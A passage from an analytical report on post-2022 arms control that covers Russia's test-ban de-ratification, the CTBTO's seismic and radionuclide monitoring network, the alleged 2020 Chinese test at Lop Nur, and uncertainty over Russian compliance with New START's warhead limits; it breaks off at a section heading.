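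Russia explained its decision on the test ban in a similar way. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, said the vote would be "a response to the United States". Withdrawing ratification put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Putin's refusal to rule out testing made the withdrawal more alarming, while Yermakov's assurances limited the damage with other countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in a commentary, quoted by Kuramitsu, that the withdrawal would not change Russia's incentives, nuclear doctrine or forces. Canada told a UN meeting that it undermined the treaty's objective. They can both be right, since the withdrawal may leave Russia's plans unchanged and still make it easier for other countries to stay out of the treaty.

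Accounts of the CFE Treaty exit diverge more. Russia presented it as the end of a long quarrel over NATO enlargement, saying that it had "left the door open" since 2007 and that the West had refused the offer (TRT World's *NATO formally suspends Cold War-era security treaty after Russia pullout*). The quarrel did predate the war by many years, but that does not explain why Russia needed to leave a treaty it was already ignoring. The Foreign Ministry said that even the treaty's "formal preservation" had become unacceptable, which comes close to admitting that the purpose of leaving was symbolic.

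Russia may also have kept what was still useful to it. It retained a vote in the test-ban organisation and access to data from a worldwide monitoring network. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, had given it no American or British data since 2011, and Russia had already left the treaty's consultative group.

The allies suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing so that it could resume if circumstances changed. Russia has ruled out a return to it. On the day Russia left, its Foreign Ministry declared any arms control agreement with NATO members impossible for the time being, TASS reported. A week later, Zhdanova told the OSCE that if talks on conventional forces ever restarted, there would be "no going back to the old CFE Treaty".

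## The nuclear-test monitoring network that kept running

The last of 32 monitoring facilities in Russia went into service in December 2023, a month after the country withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty. The facilities belong to the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, and they were still sending data abroad in autumn 2026. Few of the arrangements that let Russia and the West check each other's weapons survived the war so nearly intact. However, the network covers less than New START's checks did, because it can show that a country has exploded a nuclear device but not how many it owns.

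### How the network detects an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the network. The full network will have 321 stations of four kinds and 16 laboratories that help identify radioactive substances. According to the CTBTO, more than 90 percent of these 337 planned facilities already work.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations pick up |
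|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |

Every nuclear test since 1996 has been underground, and seismic stations are the most useful for detecting such tests. But seismometers can't distinguish a nuclear blast from an equally large chemical one, so the best proof is radioactive gas or dust detected at a radionuclide station. The wind may take days to carry it there, and a well-sealed test may leak none.

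*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the centre in Vienna finds an event. For each station, a computer compares the signal's strength over a short moment with its average over a longer period, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. It then searches for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts review and correct the resulting list, and add events the computer missed.

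Many seismic stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. When analysts combine the recordings, the signal adds up while much of the random noise cancels out. In theory, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so a 16-sensor array would be four times as sensitive as a single sensor, but the gain is smaller in practice.

The host country's specialists run each station and send the data to the CTBTO in Vienna, which makes them available to all 188 signatories. The CTBTO says the network can detect an explosion anywhere in the world equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The original goal was 1,000 tons. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

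### Russia's stations during the war

When Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it promised to keep its monitoring stations running. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that Russia's 31 stations and one laboratory make up the second-largest national share of the network, after that of the United States.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, later told Kommersant that Russia was still operating its stations and sending the data to Vienna. He had visited the newest Russian station early in 2026, and he praised the specialists who ran Russia's stations as competent and responsible. He gave the interview during a field exercise in Namibia, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an on-site inspection of a suspected nuclear test.

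Russia was therefore helping to rehearse foreign inspections for the test-ban treaty four years after it had closed its missile bases to inspectors under another treaty. It risked little by taking part, because the team was looking for planted evidence in the Namibian countryside and no one could use the procedure on Russian soil until the test-ban treaty entered into force.

Floyd's account is good evidence that Russia had not cut itself off from the network, but weaker evidence that every Russian station sent data every day, because a certified station can stop transmitting for days or weeks. Floyd also depends on Russian cooperation, and would have had little reason to complain to a Russian newspaper about small gaps.

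### The Ukrainian array beside the front line

One of the network's seismic arrays is near Malyn, Ukraine, about 100 kilometres northwest of Kyiv. The array's 24 seismometers are around two kilometres apart, and the network uses them mainly to monitor for nuclear tests more than 3,300 kilometres away. In late February and March 2022, Russian and Ukrainian forces fought just northeast of Malyn.

*Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* (Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes how a team of Norwegian and Ukrainian seismologists used the array to track the fighting. Most of the team worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests. The array's recordings went to Vienna as usual and from there to Norway, where a computer processed them almost in real time.

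The researchers treated the array's 24 sensors as separate stations because the usual way of reading an array relies on a wave crossing all the sensors as a nearly straight front. Waves from distant tests do this, but a wave from a shell landing 30 kilometres away is strongly curved and reaches each sensor from a different direction. The researchers laid a grid of possible locations over the region and calculated how long seismic waves would take to reach each sensor from each point. A computer then shifted the recordings by those times and added them together. The point where the signals lined up best gave the explosion's location, and the alignment also gave its time.

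The system located 1,282 explosions between 24 February and 3 November 2022, in an area of roughly 300 by 222 kilometres. They averaged 29 a day until the end of March, so about four-fifths of the total came in the first five weeks. The daily count peaked at 64 on 7 March and fell to two on 1 April, the day before reports that Russian troops had withdrawn from the Kyiv region. Between 1 January and the invasion, the researchers found only 53 explosions, all in daytime, which they attributed to mines and quarries.

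Within 100 kilometres of the array, the locations were accurate to within five kilometres and the times to within a second. On 20 May missiles struck the railway station in Malyn. The system registered three explosions, twelve seconds apart, almost four hours before the mayor announced the attack. Its automatic estimate was 1.4 kilometres from the crater, and manual analysis of the signals reduced the error to within 100 metres.

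On all but three days in February and March, the system detected more explosions than were listed on a website that collects reports of attacks. The comparison is rough, because reports often gave the wrong time or place and the seismic count also had errors. Distant earthquakes and rapid series of blasts could produce false detections, so the researchers screened the results by hand. They could estimate the size of a blast only roughly. Their estimate for an air strike on Chernihiv, the largest military explosion they identified, ranged from 352 to 3,083 kilograms of TNT. Because the waves came from the impact, the researchers could not tell from the waves alone who had fired.

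NORSAR's *Objective War Zone Monitoring with Seismic Data* describes how the foundation also monitors automatically for explosions near Ukraine's nuclear power plants and reports them to Norway's radiation authority.

Ukraine sent its data to Vienna under the same rules as Russia. As a signatory, Russia was entitled to a Ukrainian station's recordings, which could show where Russian missiles had landed.

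### The Russian stations that went silent in 2019

Russia had interrupted its monitoring data before, in peacetime. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Vladimir Putin's spokesman later appeared to confirm this (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

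The two radionuclide stations closest to the site went offline two days after the blast. The Moscow Times reported that a CTBTO simulation suggested this was just before any radioactive particles would have reached them. Two more stations, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped transmitting on 13 August. By then only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data.

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reported a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. The calculation does not rule out a single fault in a shared communications link, which would have cut off several stations at once, but that fault would still have had to happen in the same few days as a nuclear accident.

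Russia had an obvious motive to withhold the data, because the mixture of radioactive substances in the air could have helped foreign experts work out the design of the missile's reactor. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, thought this was probably the reason. Bilibino fits this explanation less well, because it is in the far east of Siberia, outside the area that the CTBTO's simulation covered. Russia's weather service published a short list of the isotopes it had detected, which was enough to confirm nuclear fission but revealed little about the engine.

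According to a Stimson Center news summary, two stations were back by 20 August and began sending their stored data. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, thanked Russia for its "excellent cooperation". He said this so soon after the outage that it is a reason to treat Floyd's compliments in 2026 with caution.

Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, defended Russia's position on principle, saying that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the accident was outside the CTBTO's mandate. He had a point on both counts, because the treaty was not in force and the explosion was not a nuclear test. But his argument would also allow Russia to switch off a station whenever its data became awkward.

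### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

The network's other weakness is that it cannot identify very small explosions. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

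Floyd answered the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he said the network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

Eleven days later, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the international network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT from the direction of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site some 450 miles away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to say how large it was, or whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, NPR, 2026).

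The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the organisation said it could not determine their cause from the data alone. This was consistent with Floyd's first statement, although that statement had seemed to rule out a test more firmly than the data justified. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and RBC put them roughly 100 kilometres from the test site. Locations estimated from such weak signals may be far off.

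#### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude with formulas based on past tests. One formula comes from Shagan, part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Here mb is the magnitude calculated from the first waves to arrive, and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 2.75, log Y is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27. That gives a yield of about 0.0054 kilotons, or between five and six tons of TNT.

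This assumes that the bomb was packed tightly in rock. DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock. The strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites. With that much decoupling, the explosion could have been about 380 tons. The expected factor in hard rock was only 20 to 40, according to the same report. Liang notes that China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, but other analysts have said that the salt lake there would be suitable for decoupling.

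The choice of formula matters just as much. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, complained that other seismologists had used the Shagan formula to put an Indian test at only 12 kilotons. He thought it was about 60. Sikka worked for the Indian government, which had an interest in the larger number. He cited another formula, mb = 3.93 + 0.89 log Y, for granite in Algeria and Nevada. The table applies both formulas to the 2020 event.

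| Formula | No cavity | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20 to 40) | Cavity in salt (factor 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shagan | 5 tons | 110 to 220 tons | 380 tons |
| Granite | 47 tons | 940 to 1,900 tons | 3,300 tons |

The uncertainty is wide, and none of these figures is a reliable estimate, because seismologists based the formulas on much larger explosions. Ben Dando of NORSAR, who led the Malyn study, gave NPR a similar range, from perhaps tens of tons without a cavity to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one.

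The table also shows why the CTBTO's 500-ton threshold applies only to explosions that nobody has tried to muffle. A one-kiloton test with a decoupling factor of 40 would look like a 25-ton explosion, and the network could miss it.

But hiding a test this way is difficult. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton test would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. In hard rock, radioactive gas may also seep out through cracks, so other instruments might detect a test that seismometers missed. Salt seals better, and the Soviet Union once used a salt cavity to hide a nuclear explosion from seismic stations abroad.

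#### Whether the event was a test

The seismic evidence is ambiguous. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compression waves, while rock slipping in an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves. The signal at Makanchi had the pattern of an explosion. But NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can look the same at a single station, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

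Seismologists can be much more definite when the signal is stronger. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the Lop Nur site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from across Central Asia and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes in the area more than China's past nuclear tests.

Other public evidence has not settled the matter. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They pointed out that China could have used another part of the site or left no trace on the surface.

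Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June by searching for signals shaped like those of known earlier events, a method that can find much weaker events. He covered all three days because he knew only the date of the alleged test. The automated search found thirty small events in a wide area around Lop Nur, twelve of them on 22 June, while the official bulletin listed only one. He attributed most of them to mining and other industry because of the time of day they occurred. The results, which analysts had not yet reviewed, suggest that a suspected test would have to be distinguished from many small, ordinary events.

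The United States may well have secret intelligence that makes its case stronger. On the public record, the allegation is plausible but unproven.

### The dispute over American testing

Three months before the accusation against China, Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. American officials used the accusation to explain what he had meant. Yeaw said that "equal basis" did not mean a return to megaton explosions in the atmosphere, and that the United States was comparing itself with the tests China had allegedly planned, which had yields of hundreds of tons. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center noted, however, that Energy Secretary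 Chris Wright argued that experiments without a nuclear yield were sufficient.

A U.S. State Department report of April 2025 also accused Russia of carrying out nuclear tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction since 1996, but gave no dates or places. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied in February 2026 that either Russia or China had broken the moratorium.

The monitoring network can't resolve this dispute, because a test can produce a chain reaction and still release far less energy than 500 tons of TNT. Floyd told Kommersant that the network would probably become more sensitive but would never register explosions close to zero. He said governments would need the treaty's other tools, such as consultations and on-site inspections. Rodgers and Bermudez proposed that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites without waiting for the treaty.

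Kommersant reported in September 2026 that the United States seemed to put little trust in the international network and was developing its own. The United States planned an experiment in Nevada to improve sensors for detecting foreign tests. If those sensors detected something, other countries would have to rely on Washington's account much more than they do with the international network's data, which 188 states can examine.

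### Why Russia kept the data flowing

Russian specialists run the monitoring stations in Russia and send the data electronically, so Russia does not have to admit anyone from an enemy state. Closed airspace and visa disputes therefore did not affect the stations. New START inspections, by contrast, would have brought American officers onto Russian missile bases while the United States was arming Ukraine.

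The CTBTO also shares its data with all its member states through Vienna, so Russia could not easily have cut off the Americans without also cutting off China, Kazakhstan and more than 180 other states. The United States had no easy way to retaliate against Russia alone either. By contrast, Russia could stop sending New START notifications to Washington without withholding anything from other countries, and the United States could do the same in return.

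Russia also benefited from the network, which records earthquakes and provides data for tsunami warnings. It had a military interest too, since Putin had promised to test if the United States did, and evidence of an American test from an international network would help him justify a Russian one. That military interest explains why Russia stayed in the CTBTO better than why it kept its own stations on, because the stations that would matter most for detecting an American test are outside Russia.

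The events of 2019 help distinguish between these explanations. The stations had no foreign inspectors then either, and the same large group of countries received the data, yet several stations stopped sending data when it might have revealed a military secret. The content of the data therefore probably mattered a great deal. During the war in Ukraine, Russia's seismic and radionuclide data revealed little about its deployed warheads or its plans, so Russia had less to gain by withholding the data.

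Legal obligation explains very little about which monitoring Russia continued. Russia stopped allowing inspections and sharing data under New START, which was in force, but kept sending data under the test-ban treaty, which was not in force and under which it called its data voluntary. The comparison is somewhat unfair to New START because the test ban's most intrusive check, on-site inspection, had never started. If the test-ban treaty had been in force in 2023 and other members had demanded an inspection of Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, Russia might well have refused.

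A Russian nuclear test would put the network under much greater strain. Russia could switch off its own stations, but stations in Norway and Kazakhstan would probably still record any explosion well above 500 tons. The Russian stations nearest the site could be the only ones to record a much smaller explosion clearly.

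## Limits without inspections, 2023 to 2025

The test-ban network could not be used to count the warheads on Russian missiles. After Russia stopped sending New START notifications on 28 February 2023, American officials had to estimate the number from satellites, other intelligence and old Russian declarations. They remained confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but by January 2025 they thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

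### Russia's last declaration

Russia's final figures under the treaty, for 1 September 2022, appear in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. The table compares them with the two earlier declarations reported by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022).

| Russian declaration | Deployed missiles and bombers | Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Deployed warheads |
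|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2021 | 527 | 742 | 1,458 |
| 1 March 2022 | 526 | 761 | 1,474 |
| 1 September 2022 | 540 | 759 | 1,549 |
| Treaty limit | 700 | 800 | 1,550 |
| Room left in September 2022 | 160 | 41 | 1 |

Russia could have deployed another 160 missiles and bombers without breaking the treaty, but only one more warhead.

Russia's warhead total had risen by 75 in six months, while its number of deployed missiles and bombers had risen by 14. A missile submarine returning to service could account for most of this, since Russian submarines carry 16 missiles each, but the published totals are too coarse to confirm it. American totals also fluctuated. The United States went from 1,389 warheads in September 2021 to 1,515 in March 2022, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) gives 1,420 for September 2022.

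A country whose warhead count usually fluctuates by 75 or 100 and is now one below the limit will exceed it unless the country schedules maintenance carefully or takes warheads off some missiles. Russia may well have done so.

### Three years of American assessments

The State Department published its report on 2022 at the end of January 2023. It had received Russian data and notifications for the whole year but had not inspected any Russian base. It said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, because of Russia's "close proximity to the warhead limit" and because American inspectors could not "spot-check" Russian declarations (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023).

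According to Wan's *Nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States*, the department still thought Russia was likely under the limit at the end of 2022 and had not engaged in "significant activity" above the treaty's limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant. The department classed Russia's compliance with the limit as a serious concern, whereas it found Russia in breach over inspections and the commission.

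The lack of inspections does not fully explain this doubt, because the State Department had certified Russia as compliant at the end of 2020, about nine months after inspections stopped. Russia declared 1,447 warheads that September, so it would have had to undercount by more than 100 to hide a violation. In September 2022, undercounting by two would have been enough, and two more years had passed since the last inspection.

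The department made another assessment in mid-2023, after the suspension. It found no significant Russian activity above the limits as of 1 July, but warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia did not resume verification, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. It also promised to tell two Senate committees immediately if it saw signs that Russia was breaking out of the limits.

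In January 2024 the department reported that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit in 2023, although it could not verify this (Flatoff and Kimball (2024), in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, quote both findings). A year later, in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024, the department said Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it "by a small number during portions of 2024".

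| Year | Could Washington confirm that Russia kept to 1,550? | Its best judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No | Likely under the limit at the end of the year |
| 2023 | No | Likely did not exceed the limit |
| 2024 | No | Probably close to the limit for much of the year, and may have exceeded it by a small number at times |

In the report on 2024, the department also assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. It called the possible small excess a "serious compliance concern" but did not find that Russia had broken the limit. In all three years it concluded that no strategic imbalance endangered the United States.

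The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* contrasts the finding on 2024 with the department's earlier assurance. The loss of information probably explains part of the change, as the department had predicted. If it were the only cause, the department's judgements should have become steadily more doubtful, but its judgement on 2023 was at least as favourable as its judgement on 2022. The department may therefore have had intelligence that the Russian total rose in 2024. It published no such intelligence and referred Congress to a classified annex for more detail.

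Russia could have moved closer to the limit without deciding to break it. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* (2025) reports that Russia was replacing older systems with new ones. If a new missile carries more warheads than the one it replaces, the warhead total rises even though the number of missiles stays the same.

The United States could not settle the matter through talks with Russia. It proposed an emergency meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in March 2023, and Russia promptly refused. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, offered arms control talks "without preconditions" that June. According to Flatoff and Kimball, Russia replied in a diplomatic note in December that such ideas were "completely inappropriate", citing the conflict in Ukraine. In December 2024 Russia again said that it intended to keep to the limits,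 but declined to discuss the American concerns or provide information that might ease them.

### What satellites could count

American satellites could still give good information about the limits of 700 and 800. Silos do not move, and a submarine has a fixed number of launch tubes that analysts can count when it is in port. Bombers are too large to hide easily and need long runways. Missiles on trucks are harder to follow, but they return to known bases.

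The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), by American, German and Russian arms control specialists, concluded that each side could probably monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers "with fairly high confidence". The specialists expected confidence in compliance with the warhead limit to fall over time without notifications and inspections.

Russia was also far enough below both limits that miscounting a few truck-mounted launchers would not have changed an analyst's conclusion about either one. To exceed the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, Russia would have needed another 161, about as many missiles as ten of its submarines carry. The margin under the 800 limit was smaller, but Russia would still have had to add 42 launchers or bombers without American analysts noticing.

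Satellites also remained useful because Russia apparently did not try to blind them or hide its forces from them. New START prohibited both, though Russia no longer considered itself bound by the treaty. The State Department did not include interference with satellites in its public list of Russian violations in 2024.

The warhead limit is different because a missile looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or several. Russia can put multiple warheads on most of its land-based missiles and all of its submarine missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2025). That paper cites an outside estimate of 522 missiles, 330 land-based and 192 on submarines.

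Those missiles would carry 522 warheads if each had only one, and 2,246 if Russia loaded them with all the suitable warheads it is thought to have in reserve, based on figures that Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, takes from the Federation of American Scientists. The same number of launchers could therefore carry anywhere from about 500 to 2,200 warheads. Some analysts cited by Knox think Russia has many more warheads in reserve, which would widen the range.

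American intelligence could narrow this range considerably. The United States had Russia's declared totals for each base up to September 2022, and its inspectors had seen many of the missile types before 2020. It could also watch for the work of adding warheads, which would require crews to open many missiles and bring warheads to them from storage. Knox estimates that loading all the spare warheads would take about six months for American submarines and several years for American land-based missiles, and expects similar timescales for Russia.

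This probably explains why the State Department had high confidence about large-scale activity but so little about a small excess. Adding hundreds of extra warheads would take months of work at many bases. Russia could add twenty during ordinary maintenance, and satellite photographs of that maintenance might show nothing unusual.

### A submarine leaves the shipyard

A single submarine shows the difficulty. The estimate of 192 missiles on 12 Russian submarines works out to 16 per submarine. This example assumes that each missile on one submarine carries six warheads. That is on the high side, because Knox's figures imply an average of 3.3 warheads per submarine missile now and 5.2 if Russia used its reserves.

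If a submarine carries 16 missiles with six warheads each, Russia's total falls by 96 when the crew unloads it for long maintenance and rises by 96 when it returns to service with its missiles aboard. Russia neither builds nor destroys a warhead in the process.

Now suppose that the rest of Russia's forces account for 1,480 warheads when the submarine comes back.

| Warheads on each missile | Warheads on the submarine | Russia's new total | Position against the limit |
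|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 1,544 | 6 below |
| 5 | 80 | 1,560 | 10 above |
| 6 | 96 | 1,576 | 26 above |

American analysts would see the same submarine leave the same shipyard in each case. They would have to estimate what was inside Russia's missiles to judge whether it had broken the treaty.

The date would also matter. Russia might never exceed the limit if another submarine entered maintenance a week earlier, but could exceed it for two months if the submarine entered two months later. New START's limits applied at all times, not only on the two dates a year when each side declared its numbers, so even a short excess was a violation.

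Without notifications, analysts had to estimate when a crew unloaded or reloaded a submarine's missiles. Images might show a missile being lifted into a tube, but cloud or a shelter could hide the work.

The State Department's finding of a possible excess "during portions of 2024" fits this pattern, although the department did not say publicly that submarines were the reason. If they were, Russia may have exceeded the limit because of its maintenance schedule rather than a decision to expand its arsenal. That would make an excess less alarming but would not excuse it, because Russia could have prevented it by loading fewer warheads.

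### What inspections would have added

The State Department told Congress that renewed inspections, data and notifications "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about Russia's deployed warheads in 2024, but would have been "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia was complying.

In the submarine example, the data exchange would have given Washington a fresh official total and the number of warheads at each submarine base. Notifications would have given the date of the submarine's return. A Type One inspection at its base would have provided strong evidence of whether the missiles carried four warheads or six.

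Inspectors could count warheads only at the base they visited and only on the day they were there. A visit in September would not show whether the national total had been too high in April. The hosts also had to declare how many warheads each missile carried only for missiles at the base, which excluded those on submarines on patrol.

Notifications would therefore have helped more than inspections with the doubt about 2024, which concerned a small, temporary excess. Inspections would have made the notifications and declarations more credible. Without inspections, Washington could have received a complete set of Russian figures and still been unsure whether they were accurate. This had already happened in 2022, when the State Department said it had "less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations", as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

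Russia also stopped reporting which missiles it had destroyed. For 2024, the State Department listed six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident first stages that the United States had eliminated, but it had no equivalent list for Russia. Without one, a Russian missile removed from its silo may have been destroyed or stored. That uncertainty mattered more for estimating how quickly Russia could expand its forces later than for judging its compliance.

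### Independent estimates

The best-known public estimate, from the Federation of American Scientists, put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at 1,718 in 2025. Knox breaks this down into 878 warheads on land-based missiles, 640 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. The total is 168 above the treaty limit, but the two aren't directly comparable because the treaty counts only one warhead per deployed bomber, regardless of how many are stored at its base.

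The estimate attributes 1,518 warheads to missiles and lists 58 bombers. The treaty counts each deployed bomber as one warhead, so if all 58 were deployed, the treaty total would be roughly 1,576, about 26 over the limit.

This is weak evidence of a violation. The whole excess would disappear if analysts had credited one in twenty of the 522 missiles with one warhead too many. It would also disappear if they had counted a submarine that was in long maintenance. An average submarine accounts for about 53 of the estimated warheads, so removing one would lower the total to 1,523.

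The method works better for the United States. By Knox's account, the federation estimates 970 warheads on American submarine missiles and 400 on land-based ones. Adding the 43 deployed bombers gives 1,413, six fewer than the 1,419 that the United States declared in March 2023. The match is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than it seems, because researchers could use the official American totals to adjust their estimates. For Russia, they had no official figure newer than September 2022.

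Counting only the weapons aboard bombers would lower the treaty total. On that basis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* treats the two countries' combined treaty total in March 2022 as about 100 too high. A claim that Russia had more than 1,550 deployed warheads means little without a stated method for counting bombers.

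In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Russia had about 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service, a lower figure than the federation's. The treaty limit is also 1,550, so a rounded estimate cannot show whether Russia was above or below it. The estimate does suggest that American intelligence had not detected a large build-up since the suspension.

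In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the federation's 2025 estimate as the most recent available for Russia.

### Whether the limits survived

One reading of this record is that arms limits can hold after the checks on them stop. Knox leans this way, arguing that Russia suspended New START to gain leverage over other issues, not to reject strategic arms control itself. By her figures, Russia could have deployed another 1,114 warheads, most of them on missiles and submarines it already had. American intelligence saw no sign that it had started to do so on a large scale by the end of 2024.

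That restraint is meaningful because Russia had the time and the means to exceed the limits. It could have put hundreds of warheads on its submarines within months. It also told Washington, publicly and in diplomatic correspondence, that it would keep to the limits.

Critics answer that no one could know whether Russia was keeping its promise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) called the American assessment of 2022 "little more than wishful thinking". After the report on 2024, the institute (2025) described the phrase "a small number" as "obvious gaslighting", because the United States could no longer monitor compliance.

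The criticism is partly right. The State Department never said publicly how many warheads it meant by "a small number", so outsiders could not test the claim. But it is possible to rule out a very large excess without knowing the exact total. The critics would need to show that Russia could have added several hundred warheads without American intelligence noticing. That may be possible over many years, but it would be difficult in two.

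The institute also weakened its own argument by quoting Paula DeSutter, a former US assistant secretary of state for verification, who judged that New START's verifiability was "very, very low" because of how its checks were designed. If she was right, Washington would have been uncertain whether Russia was slightly over the limits even with inspectors there, and it lost less from the suspension than the critics imply.

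The evidence differs for each of the three limits, though both readings treat them together. Russia almost certainly stayed within 700 deployed missiles and bombers and probably within 800 launchers and bombers, because satellites can count these and it had started well below both limits. It probably kept its deployed warheads near 1,550 through 2024, but it is unknown whether they always stayed at or below that number, and the State Department declined to say that they had.

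A small excess would matter little militarily, since 26 warheads are less than 2 percent of 1,550 and the United States had many more than 26 in reserve. But any excess would violate the treaty. The evidence from 2024 could satisfy a government that cares mainly about the military balance, but not one that wants proof of strict compliance.

Russia could also easily withdraw its promise, since it treated the limits as a political choice. In January 2024 Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, added a condition, saying that Russia would maintain the limits unless further "destabilizing steps" by Washington, which he did not define, made this meaningless.

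Even if Russia kept its promise completely, the United States got less from it than before. The Washington-based Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that losing the exchange of information and the commission "opens the door for worst-case scenario planning". A planner who doesn't trust the limit may prepare for more than 2,200 warheads on Russian missiles, the number they could carry if Russia added warheads from its reserves, instead of about 1,500. If the planner then recommends more American warheads, Russia will have less reason to keep to the limit, whether or not it was cheating.

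## The expiry of New START and what followed, September 2025 to late 2026

Russia had promised to keep to New START's limits for the life of the treaty, which ended on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did too. Washington never formally replied, and since the treaty expired, none has capped either country's long-range nuclear weapons.

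### Missiles and plutonium

Putin made the offer between two decisions that moved Russia away from arms control. When the INF Treaty ended in 2019, Russia had said it would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. On 4 August 2025 the Foreign Ministry announced that this restraint no longer applied, saying that American missiles of that type would soon be in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, TASS reported. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov had threatened to do this in April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

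NATO lost little when the moratorium ended. The United States believed that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile before 2019, and in November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In December 2021 Russia had proposed a version of the moratorium that barred both countries from stationing such missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. This would have kept American missiles out of Europe while letting Russia put its own in Kaliningrad, where they could reach Berlin but not the United States.

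On 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the plutonium disposition agreement of 2000, under which Russia and the United States were each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. He had suspended the agreement in 2016, so Russia was again leaving an arrangement it had stopped carrying out years before.

### An offer without inspections

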